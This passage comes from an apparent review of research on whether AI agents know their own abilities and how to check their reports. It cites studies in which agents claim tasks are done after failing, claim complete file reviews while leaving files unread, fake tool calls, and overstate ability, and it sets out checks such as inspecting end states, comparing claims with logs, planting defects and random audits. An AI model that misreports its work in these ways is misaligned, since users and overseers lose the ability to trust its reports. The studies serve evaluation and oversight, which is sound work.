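| Only A fixes | 20 | 10 | 10 |
| Only B fixes | 20 | 10 | 10 |

Each agent says yes to 40 of the 50 bugs it fixes and to 10 of the 50 it doesn't. That is a likelihood ratio of 4 and an AUROC of .80, better than any forecast on the software tasks described earlier. But both agents are guessing on the 40 bugs that only one of them can fix. If their guesses are independent, only one agent will say yes on about 20 of those bugs, and that agent will be the one that can fix the bug in only about 10 of them, so the engineer could choose as well by tossing a coin. If the agents knew their own strengths, the one that said yes might be the right choice 16 times out of 20.

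A related control can be used for forecasts made during a task. *Disentangling Task Difficulty from Run-Level Failure in Agent Failure Prediction* (2026) compares an agent's successful and failed attempts at the same task, so any difference between them can't be due to the task's difficulty.

### Twenty models and a shared sense of difficulty

Moran and Whiting applied the test of disagreements to 20 models, from older ones such as Claude 3 Haiku to GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. Their six benchmarks covered general knowledge, academic subjects, legal contracts, scientific programming and two levels of competition mathematics. For each question, they asked the model whether it could answer correctly without some form of help, such as a background passage or a worked solution, and compared its yes-or-no reply with how it did without that help.

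Moran and Whiting first checked whether the models agreed about which questions were hard. They used the tetrachoric correlation, which assumes that each model has a hidden scale of difficulty with a cutoff between yes and no, and estimates how closely the scales match. An ordinary correlation between the yes and no answers would be misleading, because some models answer yes much more readily than others. Suppose two models put 100 questions in the same order of difficulty, but one answers yes to the easiest 80 and the other only to the easiest 40. The ordinary correlation between their answers would be just .41, while the tetrachoric correlation would be 1.

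Factor analysis then looks for a few common scales that could explain the correlations among all 20 models. A single scale accounted for 55% of the variation on the general-knowledge questions and 48% on the academic questions. The models' answers largely matched on which factual questions were hard, and differed mainly in how hard a question had to be before they answered no. The legal questions fit this pattern less well, since the first scale accounted for 36% of the variation and a second one for 31%. Moran and Whiting suspect that second scales are partly an artifact of models that answer yes to almost everything or almost nothing. They treat the mathematics and programming results as exploratory because the answers violated the method's assumptions.

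The models' shared sense of difficulty was also only roughly right. On the general-knowledge questions, it correlated at .59 with a similar scale built from the models' actual results. The correlation fell to .23 without the questions on which nearly all the models agreed.

For the pairwise test, the researchers checked, for every pair of models, whether the one that was more confident about a question also did better on it. They measured this with Kendall's tau, a correlation that is 0 when differences in confidence are unrelated to differences in results. The average was .037 on general knowledge, .025 on olympiad mathematics and .072 on MathBench, the easier mathematics benchmark. These correlations are tiny, though larger than chance would produce.

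Even a small positive tau needn't mean that a model knows anything about particular questions. For example, a strong agent might be able to fix the easiest 70 of 100 bugs and a weak one the easiest 40, with each saying yes to exactly the bugs it can fix. On the 30 bugs where they differ, only the more confident agent succeeds. But each agent could give these answers knowing only the shared order of difficulty and how good it was overall. When Moran and Whiting compared only models with similar overall success rates, the relationship disappeared on every benchmark except MathBench.

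This control is strict, because an accurate report of an agent's overall ability would also be useful evidence about that agent. But the models didn't seem able to give one, since their overall confidence was only weakly related to their overall accuracy. Models that readily answered yes on one benchmark tended to do so on others, which may reflect a general habit of expressing confidence. Google's Gemini models were consistently the most overconfident, and Gemini 3 Pro's near-certainty on the software tasks fits this pattern.

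MathBench was an exception because models trained to reason at length often solved the problem while considering whether they could. The relationship there came almost entirely from pairs in which one model had this training and the other didn't. Moran and Whiting don't count it as self-knowledge. This matters less to the engineer, because a forecast based on her agent's attempt describes that agent rather than AI systems in general.

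The yes-or-no format may hide some self-knowledge, because a model that is 95% sure and one that is 60% sure will both say yes. In a smaller experiment, the researchers measured confidence more finely by asking a model the same question 20 times and counting how often it said yes. They did this for one model on most benchmarks and two on general knowledge, and compared the result with the average of all the models' single answers. The group's average predicted the model's success better in six of the seven comparisons and practically tied in the seventh. For GPT-4o on MathBench, for example, AUROC was .74 using the group's answers and .63 using its own. Averaging probably explains part of that gap.

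### What models know about their strong and weak subjects

Blandfort and Pawar used the other three controls. Their 12 entries came from nine models, because they ran Claude Sonnet 5, GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek V4 Pro both with and without reasoning. Eight of their nine evaluations concerned conduct, such as whether a model gives in to a user who wrongly disagrees with it. In the ninth, which measured ability, each model answered 20 multiple-choice questions in each of 57 academic subjects and predicted its accuracy in each one. The researchers chose their prompts using 34 subjects and reported results for the other 23.

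The figures below are correlations between predicted and measured rates. For ability, they show how well each method identified a model's relatively strong and weak subjects.

| Basis of the prediction | Ability | Average of all nine evaluations |
|---|---|---|
| The model on itself, from a description | .06 | .04 |
| The model on AI agents in general, from a description | .10 | .16 |
| Other models on themselves, from a description | −.10 | .10 |
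| The model on itself, shown the questions | .43 | .24 |
| The model on AI agents in general, shown the questions | .40 | .28 |
| Other models on themselves, shown the questions | .62 | .35 |
| Other models' measured results | .83 | .53 |

A model's account of its strong and weak subjects was almost worthless when it had only a description to go on. Its predictions improved a great deal when it saw the actual questions, but they improved nearly as much when it was predicting for AI agents in general. The average of other models' forecasts about themselves did better still, at .62. Other models' measured results did best, at .83, without anyone having to ask the model anything. Someone who wants to know where a new model is weak can therefore learn more from other models' scores in each subject than from the model's own account.

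Across the nine evaluations, plain self-reports did not detectably improve predictions based on other models' results. Self-reports made after seeing the questions helped a little, mainly on two of the conduct tests. Asking a model about itself did change the overall level of its answers, usually in a flattering direction. The frontier models' plain self-reports were not detectably better than the smaller models', though the comparison was too imprecise to rule out a modest improvement.

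Further checks gave the same result. The published prompts used "you" to describe the situation even when the final question was about AI agents in general, which might have led models to describe themselves. The researchers therefore rewrote the instructions without the word, leaving only the test questions unchanged. On five evaluations, the correlation was .37 for questions about the model and .38 for questions about a typical AI. They also had six of the models predict their own and one another's results by name. On ability, the predictions had a correlation of .16 with the results when models predicted their own and .15 when they predicted another model's. Llama 3.3 was the worst at predicting its own results, with a correlation of .07, while the other five models predicted Llama's results with correlations between .29 and .50.

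When the researchers repeated the naming test and showed the models the questions, the models did seem to show self-knowledge. Their predictions correlated with actual results at .41 when the prompt named the model itself and .21 when it named another. But a model's predictions about another model matched its own results (.28) better than the other model's (.21). Reading a question apparently triggers some of the same processing as answering it, and this affects the forecast whichever model the prompt names. The naming test used the 34 development subjects. On the 23 test subjects, a related advantage nearly disappeared, with models' forecasts about themselves matching their own results at .43 and other models' results at .40.

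Past results also helped models make predictions, but models predicted their own results no better than they predicted another model's. Over five evaluations, the correlation between predicted and actual results was .24 when models read their own records and predicted their own later results, and .25 when they read another model's record and predicted that model's results.

### When finding no self-knowledge means little

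The near-tie between .43 and .40 is weak evidence that models lack self-knowledge, because there was so little of it to have. Blandfort and Pawar estimate how much of the variation in a model's results is specific to that model:

specific share = 1 − (r / c)²

Here r is the correlation between the model's results and the average of the other models' results, and c is the highest correlation that random noise in the results allows. For ability, the specific share was only about 4%, which means r was within about 2% of c. Because models find nearly the same subjects hard, even a model that understood its own peculiarities perfectly could hardly have predicted its results better than a perfect generic forecast.

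Still, a model that knew only how AI systems in general perform in each subject could have scored .83, while the models tested scored .06, or .43 when shown the questions. So the ability test shows that the models are poor judges of which subjects are hard for AI, but it leaves open whether they know anything specific to themselves.

One of the conduct tests left far more room for self-knowledge, because about 97% of the reliable variation was specific to the model. The model played an airline's customer-service agent, with a customer pressing it to break company rules. Plain self-reports had a correlation of .01 with what the models did, and self-reports made after seeing the start of the case had a correlation of .11. These low correlations are stronger evidence against self-knowledge than they would be in a test with less model-specific variation. But each rests on only seven tasks, and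 the start of a case gives little information for predicting a long conversation. Some of the variation may also consist of quirks that no model could be expected to report.

Ability is also harder for a model to predict than conduct in one respect. To predict whether it will answer a question correctly, a model has to predict its answer and judge whether that answer is right. A model that has learned the wrong date for a battle could predict its answer perfectly and still be wrong that the answer will be correct.

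Models that do poorly in the same subjects can still fail on different questions within them. *Masked by Consensus* (Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues, 2026) compared three small models and found that any two were both right or both wrong on about 80% of factual questions and 75% of mathematics problems. On the remaining fifth to a quarter, one model was right and the other wrong, so a model's self-report could reflect something specific to that model.

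### Signals inside the model

Ashuach and colleagues looked for this knowledge inside the models instead of asking for it. As a language model processes a question, it computes numbers called activations. Researchers can train a simple classifier, called a probe, to predict from these activations whether the model will answer correctly. *No Answer Needed* (2025) describes probes that make this prediction after the model has processed the question but before it starts to answer.

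A probe, like a forecast, may succeed by detecting how hard the question is. To test this, Ashuach and colleagues also trained probes to predict one model's success from *another* model's activations. Across all the questions, these probes generally worked about as well as those trained on the model's own activations. On questions that only one of the two models answered correctly, a model's own activations had an advantage of about 5% for factual recall and none for mathematics. This makes sense if whether a model has memorized a fact depends on its own training, while any model that reads a mathematics problem can detect how difficult it is. An agent's report that it remembers how a software library works might therefore be more specific to that agent than its forecast of whether it will fix a bug, though nobody in these studies tested that.

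The factual advantage was small, but it shows that a comparison over all questions can easily miss self-knowledge. *Generalized Correctness Models* (2025) reports that, after training, Qwen2.5-72B was better than Llama3-70B at predicting whether Llama3-70B's answers were right, and concludes that models have little special knowledge of their own correctness. Ashuach and colleagues argue that such conclusions may be premature, because a probe or model can use what two systems have in common, which hides whatever is particular to one of them.

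A signal in the activations may also be available in the text. *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (2026) examined a model that runs the same layers repeatedly. For answers that had not yet stated a result after 48 tokens (words or pieces of words), a probe of the activations predicted eventual success with an AUROC of .76, compared with .64 for a simple classifier that read the question and those 48 tokens. But a language model trained to judge the same text did about as well as the probe across questions. The probe still had some predictive power when comparing two answers to the same question, where the question's difficulty cannot help.

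Long reasoning can make such signals harder to read. *LLMs Encode Their Failures* (2026) reports that when the open model GPT-OSS-20B reasoned at length, a simple probe reached an AUROC of only .64 on one measure of success, while a more complex probe reached .76. Agents' tasks take even longer, so a probe that works on trivia questions may fail on a bug that takes dozens of steps to fix.

None of this improves the stated forecast, because a model may have useful information and not use it when it answers. Moran and Whiting found signs of this in the short explanations that models wrote before saying yes or no. They trained a crude classifier on features of the question and the explanation, such as its length and how often it contained words like "maybe" and "stuck." On the legal questions, the classifier predicted Gemini Flash's success with an AUROC of .79, compared with .47 for the model's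 own answers. The classifier had an advantage because it had learned from earlier right and wrong answers. Still, an engineer who has kept her agent's explanations and results could build something similar. She might start with length, since longer explanations tended to come before wrong answers.

### Models trained to predict themselves

Training can teach a model to report some facts about itself that other models have trouble learning. In *Looking Inward*, Binder, Chua and colleagues (2024) asked models to predict a property of the answer they would give to a prompt, such as its second character or whether it would be an even number, without writing the answer out first. Before training, models were about as accurate as always guessing the most common result. Training GPT-4o on 30,000 examples of its own behavior raised its accuracy on new sets of prompts from 33% to 49%.

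The researchers then trained a second model on the same facts about the first. Llama 3.1 70B predicted its own behavior 17 percentage points more accurately than GPT-4o did. GPT-4o is the stronger model, so it should have done at least as well if these facts were all that mattered. In another experiment, the researchers changed how a trained model behaved without giving it any new facts about itself, and its predictions shifted to match the new behavior.

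*Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language* (2025) warns that a model may predict its own outputs better than another model's simply because the two models differ, not because either can introspect. This is a fair objection to the comparison between Llama and GPT-4o, but it is less convincing against the experiment in which the predictions changed along with the behavior, since that involved a single model.

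The more serious limit for someone weighing an agent's claim of ability is that the models were predicting small details of their answers, such as the second character. A model can partly run the short computation that determines that character while it considers the question, but it can't do that with a long bug fix. Binder and colleagues also found that models struggled to predict properties of longer outputs, such as stories. Blandfort and Pawar trained four models on records of each model's own behavior. The models got better at predicting that behavior, but the training also changed it, and the improvement didn't carry over broadly to other kinds of behavior.

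### Questionnaires about conduct

Models describe their general behavior about as poorly as they describe their abilities. Contreras (2026), in *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models*, wrote 300 questionnaire items about habits particular to language models, such as refusing harmless requests, and asked each of 25 models every item 30 times. The models answered very consistently, but the average correlation between their self-descriptions and people's ratings of their actual responses was .09, well below the .29 typical of people rating their own abilities. The correlation was much higher only for wordiness, at .40, and with 25 models even that could be chance.

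Taubenfeld, Gekhman and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Alignment of Behavioral Dispositions in LLMs*, found a similar gap in models' advice. All 25 models they tested rated themselves in the lower half of an impulsiveness scale. But when the researchers gave them dilemmas on which people were divided, most models recommended the impulsive choice more than half the time.

The results also depend on how researchers ask. In *Rethinking Psychometric Evaluation of LLMs*, Kocielnik, Han and colleagues (2026) asked 11 models about specific behaviors, then tested those behaviors in the same conversation. On three tasks, the models' answers correlated with their behavior at .40 on average, while scores on a standard personality test did not predict it. People also judge themselves better on specific questions than on broad ones. But when the questions and the test were in separate conversations,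 the relationship disappeared for nine of the 11 models, so in many cases the models were probably acting in line with what they had just written. Contreras also measured the same habits with direct statements and with short scenarios, and the two versions produced unrelated rankings of the 25 models.

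## How to check an agent's report that a task is done

An agent's claim that it finished a task is easier to check than a forecast of what it can do, because the work it describes already exists. Checking also matters beyond the single task, because teams often judge an agent by how many tasks it has completed. If that count comes from the agent's own "done" messages, the track record contains only self-reports and no independent assessment.

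A record based on an agent's completion claims can greatly overstate its success. In *CURA*, Kumar, Tayebati and colleagues (2026) ran two agents on 361 tasks in desktop programs such as browsers and spreadsheets. One agent claimed to have finished 92% of the tasks but solved 80%, and the other claimed 59% but solved 31%.

Users can't be relied on to notice when an agent's report is false. Mittal, Neville and colleagues (2026), in *Babysitting AI Agents*, used Reddit posts to list 23 ways agents fail the people who delegate to them, including misreporting what they did. They then asked 73 experienced users about these failures. The users thought the failures they rated most severe were also the hardest to notice.

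### How often agents claim success after failing

Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, gave 12 models, including Claude Fable 5, GPT-5.6 and Grok 4.6, five jobs that involved reading many files, such as auditing a billing service or vetting 240 mathematical proofs. The files were never too long for a model to take in at once. In 67.9% of the 1,140 runs, the agent left at least one required file completely unread. In about 53% of those incomplete runs, the agent explicitly claimed a complete review, and in another 27% its final report didn't mention the gap. If both count as misleading, the share of incomplete runs with a misleading report ranged from 59% for Claude Opus 5 to 96% for the smallest GPT-5.6 model.

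Smyth and colleagues did not classify the reports of agents that had opened every file. But even if all of those agents claimed a complete review, such a claim would have been right only 47% of the time. The researchers made the jobs demanding because simpler sets of files did not reliably produce the behavior, so it may well be less common in everyday work.

In *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure*, Advani (2026) studied agents on AppWorld, a benchmark of errands in simulated apps for email, shopping and payments. An agent can record "success" or "fail" when it stops, and a program separately checks what changed in the apps. The agents recorded success in 75.8% of the 1,879 failed attempts that had a recorded status. These were old models, such as GPT-4o and LLaMA-3. Advani left out two of the four agent designs because they record success every time they finish, which makes their reports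 uninformative.

Advani found lower rates of false claims of success among newer models in simulated customer service. In just under half of the failed airline and retail cases, the agent's last message told the customer that the job was done. In phone support, where the simulated customer could also check the result, this happened in 3% of failed cases. Agents may make fewer false claims when somebody else can see the outcome, but phone support was the only setting where the customer could check, and it differs from the others in many other ways.

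The most recent models also falsely report that tasks are done. *RUIBench* (Bai, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) tested two agents that controlled simulated robots in tasks such as building a toy house from a picture. Claude Code, running Claude Opus 5.5, claimed to have finished the task in 82.1% of its failed attempts, and Codex, running GPT-6 Astra, did so in 70.9%.

Agents already check their work before they stop, but these checks often miss errors. In *Can Terminal Agents Trust Their Own Verification?*, Luo, Wei and colleagues (2026) studied ten agents on command-line tasks. They identified when each agent first had a complete solution, rebuilt the state of the machine at that moment, and ran the official grader on it. The agents checked 99.5% of these solutions. Their checks caught 61% of the wrong ones, and the agents repaired about half of those. When a check found no problem, the solution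 was correct only 52% of the time.

### Why precision must be compared with the base rate

Only 32% of the first solutions were correct, so passing the agent's own check raised the chance that a solution was correct from 32% to 52%. About 90% of the correct solutions passed the check, as did about 39% of the wrong ones. A pass therefore has a likelihood ratio of about 2.3, which makes it moderate evidence that the solution works.

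A claim that is right four times in five can be much weaker evidence, as the two agents in Kumar and colleagues' study show. The stronger agent used the model Qwen3.7-plus, and the weaker one was UI-TARS-1.5-7B, a small open model.

| | Stronger agent | Weaker agent |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks solved, of 361 | 290 (80.3%) | 113 (31.3%) |
| Completion claims | 331 | 214 |
| False claims | 64 | 118 |
| Share of claims that were right | 80.7% | 44.9% |
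| Claimed completion when it had solved the task | 92% | 85% |
| Claimed completion when it had failed | 90% | 48% |
| Likelihood ratio of a claim | 1.02 | 1.8 |

The stronger agent solved 80.3% of all tasks and 80.7% of the tasks it claimed to have finished, so its claims provided almost no information about whether a given task was solved. The weaker agent solved 31% of all tasks and 45% of those it claimed to have finished. Its claims were more informative, even though most of them were wrong.

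The stronger agent's work is still far more likely to be right, so this is no reason to use the weaker one. But the evidence for the stronger agent's reliability comes from grading its work, and its claims add nothing to that. The difference between the two ratios is unlikely to be luck. With these numbers of tasks, the 95% interval is about .94 to 1.11 for the stronger agent and 1.5 to 2.1 for the weaker one.

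One kind of report from the stronger agent was useful. It could refuse a task as impossible before starting, and all 20 of its refusals were correct. Those refusals probably account for most of the 23 solved tasks on which it made no completion claim. Leaving out the refusals raises the ratio for its completion claims only to about 1.1.

Kumar and colleagues also count 142 runs in which the weaker agent declared failure, against none for the stronger one, and conclude that greater capability removed the willingness to report trouble. That conclusion is doubtful, because the weaker agent hit its 100-step limit in 147 runs, exactly the number in which it did not claim completion. It apparently "declared failure" only when it ran out of steps. The lack of a completion claim was still informative, since the agent had solved only 17 of those 147 tasks.

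In Luo and colleagues' results, too, a passed self-check was stronger evidence when the agent was weaker. For Qwen3.5-9B, the weakest of their agents, it raised the chance of a correct solution from 12% to 30%, a likelihood ratio of about 3.1. For GPT-5.5, it raised the chance from 49% to 64%, a ratio of about 1.8. One plausible reason is that a strong agent avoids obvious errors and has trouble noticing the errors it still makes.

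Both robot agents claimed completion almost every time they succeeded, so their ratios are about 1.2 for Claude Code and 1.4 for Codex. Claude Code claimed completion in 94.6% of attempts and succeeded in about 70%, while Codex claimed it in 91.8% and succeeded in 72%. Ranking the agents by how often they claimed completion would therefore put them in the wrong order, although the difference in success rates is small enough that it could be due to chance.

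### Four checks on finished work

#### Inspect the end state

The engineer should first check the result of the work, as she did when she tested the agent's forecasts, because a message on the screen is not enough. In *Constructing Challenging Browser-Use Tasks by Controlled Environment Interventions*, Yin, Guan and colleagues (2026) ran agents on 519 tasks on imitation websites, once normally and once with an obstacle. Some obstacles were fake confirmations, in which the site showed a success message but the server had saved nothing. Agents failed 70% of those runs, though re-reading the saved data would have exposed the problem. Across all the obstacles, between 54% and 85% of the runs that an agent declared finished had failed, depending on the model. The obstacles lowered the agents' pass rate by 23 percentage points on average, and people's by 10 on a first attempt.

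A good check also covers changes the agent should not have made. In one of Yin and colleagues' tasks, the agent had to mark five unread invoice emails as read. An agent that also marked a sixth, unrelated email failed the task.

Most of the work is listing the required and forbidden changes for each type of task. A program can then check every run with almost no further effort, but it will miss anything the list leaves out.

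When no program can check an agent's report, another AI model may be able to, but like any other grader, it needs checking before a team relies on it. Bai and colleagues gave a fresh judge only the last images that the robot agents had received, and it identified 70% of Claude Code's false claims and 81% of Codex's. But Kumar and colleagues' judge, which saw a single screenshot, did no better than chance. Advani's judges, which read transcripts of the agent's work, never exceeded an AUROC of .65, apparently because confident closing messages skewed their verdicts.

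The check should also cover the whole task, because an agent can place every block successfully and still build the wrong house. When Bai and colleagues told the robot agents whether each grasp and placement had worked, the agents still claimed completion in 81.2% of failures, down from 87.5% without that feedback.

#### Compare the claim with the action log

Some work leaves no end state to inspect. A security review that reports no problems looks the same whether the agent read every file or none. In these cases, the engineer can check the log for each action the agent reports. If the agent says all the tests pass, the log should contain a test run after the last edit, with output showing that they all passed.

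Smyth and colleagues automated this check for whether an agent had read a file. They listed the lines that occur in only one file, then searched the agent's tool output for them. They also searched the logs of any subagents, the helper agents that the main agent had given part of the work. If none of a file's unique lines appeared in any of these records, the agent had not read that file.

This check takes little effort as long as the harness saves every command and its output in a log the agent can't edit. Smyth and colleagues cite an investigation by METR, an independent evaluator, into OpenAI agents that broke into the AI platform Hugging Face. METR found clear evidence of faked tool calls in at least 96 of roughly 1,300 transcripts.

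The length of the log is also worth checking. Claims that Kumar and colleagues' stronger agent made within ten steps were right 88% of the time, while those it made after more than fifty steps were right 41% of the time. An engineer who can't check everything could start with the longest runs, though she would still miss cases where an agent takes a few tidy steps and gets the wrong result.

A log also doesn't show whether the agent understood what it read. In about one in six of the runs where Smyth and colleagues' agents opened every file, they covered less than half of the lines, and even an agent that covers every line may not review them well.

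#### Plant known defects

The engineer can test how good a review is by hiding problems in the material beforehand. Smyth and colleagues planted one to four in each set of files, such as a fraud alarm whose response someone had switched off. They first confirmed that a model shown only the relevant files reported each problem, and that it stopped reporting the problem once they removed it.

Agents that falsely claimed a complete review missed 58% of the planted defects, while agents that had opened every file missed 32%. Agents that admitted their review was incomplete missed the most, 77%. Admitting the gaps therefore didn't indicate better work, but it did give the user a reason to look again.

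Planted bugs also allow a rough estimate of how many genuine bugs the agent missed. Suppose the engineer plants ten bugs, and the agent finds six of them along with 12 genuine ones. If the genuine bugs are about as hard to find as the planted ones, the agent has found about 60% of them too, so there were about 20 and about eight remain. With only ten planted bugs, this estimate is imprecise. Even an agent that finds all ten could be missing a quarter of similar bugs.

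This check takes an expert's time because the planted defects have to be realistic. Someone must also remember to remove them afterward. The check provides little evidence about kinds of defect that nobody thought to plant.

#### Audit a random sample

A person who carefully redoes or inspects a few finished tasks may catch problems that no other check was designed to find. This check takes the most work per task, so the engineer has to limit it to a sample, which she should choose at random. If she audits 30 claimed successes and finds nothing wrong, she can be 95% confident that no more than about 10% of the agent's claims of success are false. That may be good enough for changes to button labels but not to the login service.

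She should also audit some tasks that the agent reported as failed or left without a report. Otherwise she will know how often its "done" messages are right but have no base rate to compare that with. The audited success rate can then replace the count of "done" messages as the agent's track record.

An auditor who mainly wants to find bad work can do better than checking at random. Advani trained a simple classifier on the wording of past customer-service transcripts and used it to flag the most suspicious 10%. These contained 72% of the false successes, while a random 10% would contain about 10% of them. Half of the flagged cases were false alarms. The classifier lost much of its accuracy when it moved from airlines to retail or back, and needed 50 to 100 labeled examples of each kind to recover. Because the flagged cases are unusually bad, the auditor can't use them to estimate the agent's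 overall success rate, so it makes sense to keep part of the audit random.

### Mistake or dishonesty

An agent makes an honest mistake when it reports what its evidence supports but is wrong. It is dishonest when it reports something its evidence contradicts to make someone believe it. The studies can show that a report contradicts the agent's evidence, but not that the agent meant to deceive. Smyth and colleagues therefore count a report as an overclaim if it conflicts with the agent's own record of its actions, whatever the reason.

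Much of the evidence suggests that agents make false reports through carelessness. Claude Code made 70% of its false claims about the robot tasks without looking at the scene again, and Codex made 92% of its false claims that way. For Codex, the judge that recognized most of these failures was the same model starting afresh, so the model could often see the failure when asked to look. Smyth and colleagues saw a similar lapse when they gave a model a single faulty proof to approve. The model sometimes restated the faulty step correctly in its reports and claimed to have checked the argument line by line. It may have recognized a familiar proof and never compared it with the one on the page, though this is only their interpretation.

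One of Kumar and colleagues' agents wrote in its reasoning, "At this point, I should declare the task as infeasible," and then reported the task as done. Its instructions told it not to second-guess an earlier stage of the system, which had judged the task possible. Seven impossible tasks got past that stage, and in four of them the agent correctly concluded that the task was impossible but deferred to the earlier judgment. A report made this way is false, but the people who wrote the instructions share the blame for it. Kumar and colleagues found no evidence of strategic deception, but they did not set out to test for it.

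A proper test of whether an agent is deceptive or careless would change something that matters only to a deceptive agent. For instance, researchers could tell the agent in half the runs that nobody will read the log, and see whether false claims become more common while the quality of the work stays the same. None of these studies ran such a test.

The engineer can work out how strongly a claim counts as evidence without knowing whether the agent is careless or deceptive, because the likelihood ratio is the same whatever causes the false claims. But the cause does affect how she should respond. An instruction to re-read the saved data before stopping could help a careless agent a good deal, but a deceptive one could report that it had done so when it hadn't.

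## How incentives distort reports of ability

Most of the agents in the studies so far had nothing to gain by overstating their abilities. An agent in commercial use may have an incentive to do so, because a confident answer can win it the task. Job applicants have the same incentive, and psychologists have spent decades measuring how much it changes what applicants say about themselves.

### Claims to skills that don't exist

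One way to catch inflated claims is to ask people about tasks that don't exist. Anderson, Warner and Spencer (1984) mixed invented tasks with real ones in a self-assessment. *Measuring Faking Using the Overclaiming Instrument* (Bing and Davison, 2021) gives "matrixing solvency files" and "dusting votres" as examples of invented tasks. *Liar! Liar! (when Stakes are Higher)* (Dunlop, Bourdage and colleagues, 2019) cites the 1984 study and two others to report that people who claimed to have done invented tasks did worse on objective performance tests.

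*They Don't Do It Often, But They Do It Well* (Levashina, Morgeson and Campion, 2009) covered 17,368 real candidates for US government jobs. A questionnaire about their past experience included three hidden, invented items. The instructions warned that candidates could lose the job for giving false answers, yet 24% claimed at least one of the three. The table gives average scores on a scale where the overall average is 100 and one standard deviation is 10.

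| Invented items claimed | Candidates | Self-described experience | Job knowledge test | Verbal test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 13,212 | 98.9 | 100.9 | 101.1 |
| One | 2,830 | 102.3 | 97.8 | 97.6 |
| Two | 1,217 | 105.3 | 95.7 | 94.8 |
| All three | 109 | 108.2 | 89.4 | 83.6 |

The more invented items candidates claimed, the better they described themselves and the worse they did on both tests.

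Candidates claimed some of the invented items far more often than others. Only 2% said they had used a nonexistent government form with a specific number. About 9% claimed a made-up budgeting technique, which they also had to explain, and 21% claimed "Johnson's Dyadic Approach" to avoiding conflict in teams. Levashina and colleagues suggest that people exaggerate most when nobody can check their claims. Morgeson, Delaney-Klinger and colleagues (2004), in *Self-Presentation Processes in Job Analysis*, make a similar argument about statements of ability, which are harder to verify than statements about tasks.

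A claim to an invented skill is false, but it isn't always a deliberate lie. Almost everyone has tried to avoid conflict in a team, and some candidates may have assumed that their usual method had a name they'd never learned. One wrote of the budgeting technique, "Don't know what the technique is, but have most likely used it often."

### Separating knowledge from exaggeration

Counting false claims alone doesn't show how much a person really knows. The over-claiming technique, which Paulhus and colleagues introduced in its modern form in 2003, measures both. Their questionnaire lists 150 names and terms from ten fields, such as hydroponics, and 30 of them are inventions, such as "cholarine." People rate how familiar they are with each one. If R is the share of real items a person claims to know and F is the share of invented ones, then

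accuracy = z(R) − z(F)

bias = ½ [z(R) + z(F)]

where z converts each share to a point on the bell curve, as it did for AUROC. Someone who claims 80% of the real items and 40% of the invented ones has an accuracy of 1.09 and a bias of .29. Someone who claims only 50% of the real items but 10% of the invented ones has a higher accuracy, 1.28, and a bias of −.64. The second person claims less but is better at telling what they know from what they don't.

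Bing and colleagues tested in 2011 whether measuring people's claims to know invented items could correct for faking. They had 408 students complete a personality test and the over-claiming questionnaire, some under ordinary instructions and others as if applying to a university they wanted to attend. Among the pretend applicants, claims to know invented items correlated .47 with self-rated ambition but only .03 with later grades. Adding those claims to a formula for predicting grades raised the weight on ambition from .32 to .44, because this adjusted for the exaggerated part of the ambition score. Under ordinary instructions, the same correction added nothing.

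In Bing and Davison's example, two candidates have the same entrance-test score and self-rated ambition, but one claims to know many more invented items. The formula predicts a grade average of 3.31 for that candidate and 3.56 for the other. If a scholarship required a predicted average of 3.5, only the candidate who exaggerated less would get it.

In a similar study in 2015, Feeney and Goffin asked people applying for a pretend retail job about academic topics, and found almost no link between over-claiming and faking. Dunlop and colleagues think this is because nobody would expect knowing about those topics to help them get the job. To test this explanation, Dunlop's team had 252 people answer once honestly and once as if applying for an accounting job. When people answered as applicants, their over-claiming rose by .75 standard deviations on topics relevant to the job and by .43 on irrelevant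 ones. Anyone using this method on a coding agent should therefore ask it about made-up programming tools rather than made-up novelists.

### How much faking harms prediction

Dunlop and colleagues cite a 1999 meta-analysis by Viswesvaran and Ones as showing that people can easily inflate their answers. In one experiment that Levashina and colleagues describe, people who were told to fake their answers raised their scores on a life-history questionnaire by one standard deviation. Real applicants also describe themselves more favorably than non-applicants do. In a 2017 study by Anglim and colleagues, the difference was between .73 and 1.06 standard deviations on four desirable traits.

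Differences between groups could partly reflect who applies. *Do applicants fake?* avoids this problem by comparing job applicants' personality test results with their own later results on the same test, taken under instructions to be honest. A significant number turned out to have faked the first time. Bing and Davison cite 2007 research estimating that up to 30% to 50% of applicants fake.

Researchers disagree about how much exaggeration matters. It can change how candidates rank, because some people exaggerate more than others and weak candidates have more room to do it. Joseph Rosse, who compared 197 applicants at a ski resort with 73 of its employees, makes this point in the Los Angeles Times' *Who's More Motivated to Fake It on a Personality Test*. Hogan, however, argues that presenting oneself well is a useful social skill, so people who fake might even do better at work. *Strategic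 Selves* (2026) reports a large test, in military selection, of whether faking can sometimes strengthen the link between scores and performance.

Many personality tests include a scale meant to catch people who claim unlikely virtues, such as always apologizing for their mistakes. Correcting test scores with such a scale doesn't improve prediction. This could mean that faking does little harm or that the scale doesn't measure faking. Bing and Davison favor the second explanation because acquaintances' descriptions of a person also predict that person's score on the scale. This suggests that some people who claim these virtues really have them.

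Levashina and colleagues' figures partly support both sides. Self-described experience correlated .17 with job knowledge among candidates who claimed no invented items, and .15 among all candidates, so the exaggerators hardly lowered the correlation. But if scores in each group follow a bell curve, the exaggerators, who were 24% of the candidates, would make up about 41% of the top tenth on self-described experience. Faking would therefore affect an employer who picked from the top of that list much more than the correlation suggests. However, these correlations are with scores on a knowledge test, not with job performance.

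Dunlop and colleagues' last experiment is evidence against Hogan's view. In a realistic hiring simulation with 259 people, those who over-claimed more while applying behaved worse after they were selected.

### The Confidence Game

*The Confidence Game* (Arghal, Sarkar and Saeedi Bidokhti, 2026) models the same conflict of interest mathematically, as a game between a user and an AI agent. In each of two rounds, the user has one task, and finishing it is worth a dollar to her. She can do it herself, which always works and costs 50 cents of effort, or pay the agent 10 cents to try. Doing it herself leaves her with 50 cents. If the agent's chance of success is p, delegating leaves her with p dollars minus 10 cents on average, so she should delegate only if p is above 60%.

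Each task is either easy for the agent, with an 85% chance of success, or hard, with a 15% chance. Only the agent knows which, and it reports either 85% or 15% to the user. It collects the fee whenever the user delegates the task, even if it then fails.

The user doesn't know whether her agent is honest or how able it is. An honest agent always reports the true figure, while a strategic one reports whatever will earn it the most. An able agent finds 80% of tasks easy and a weak one 20%. She revises her beliefs about the agent's honesty and ability as she goes, but she sees how it performs on a task only if she delegates that task.

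#### Why honesty doesn't last

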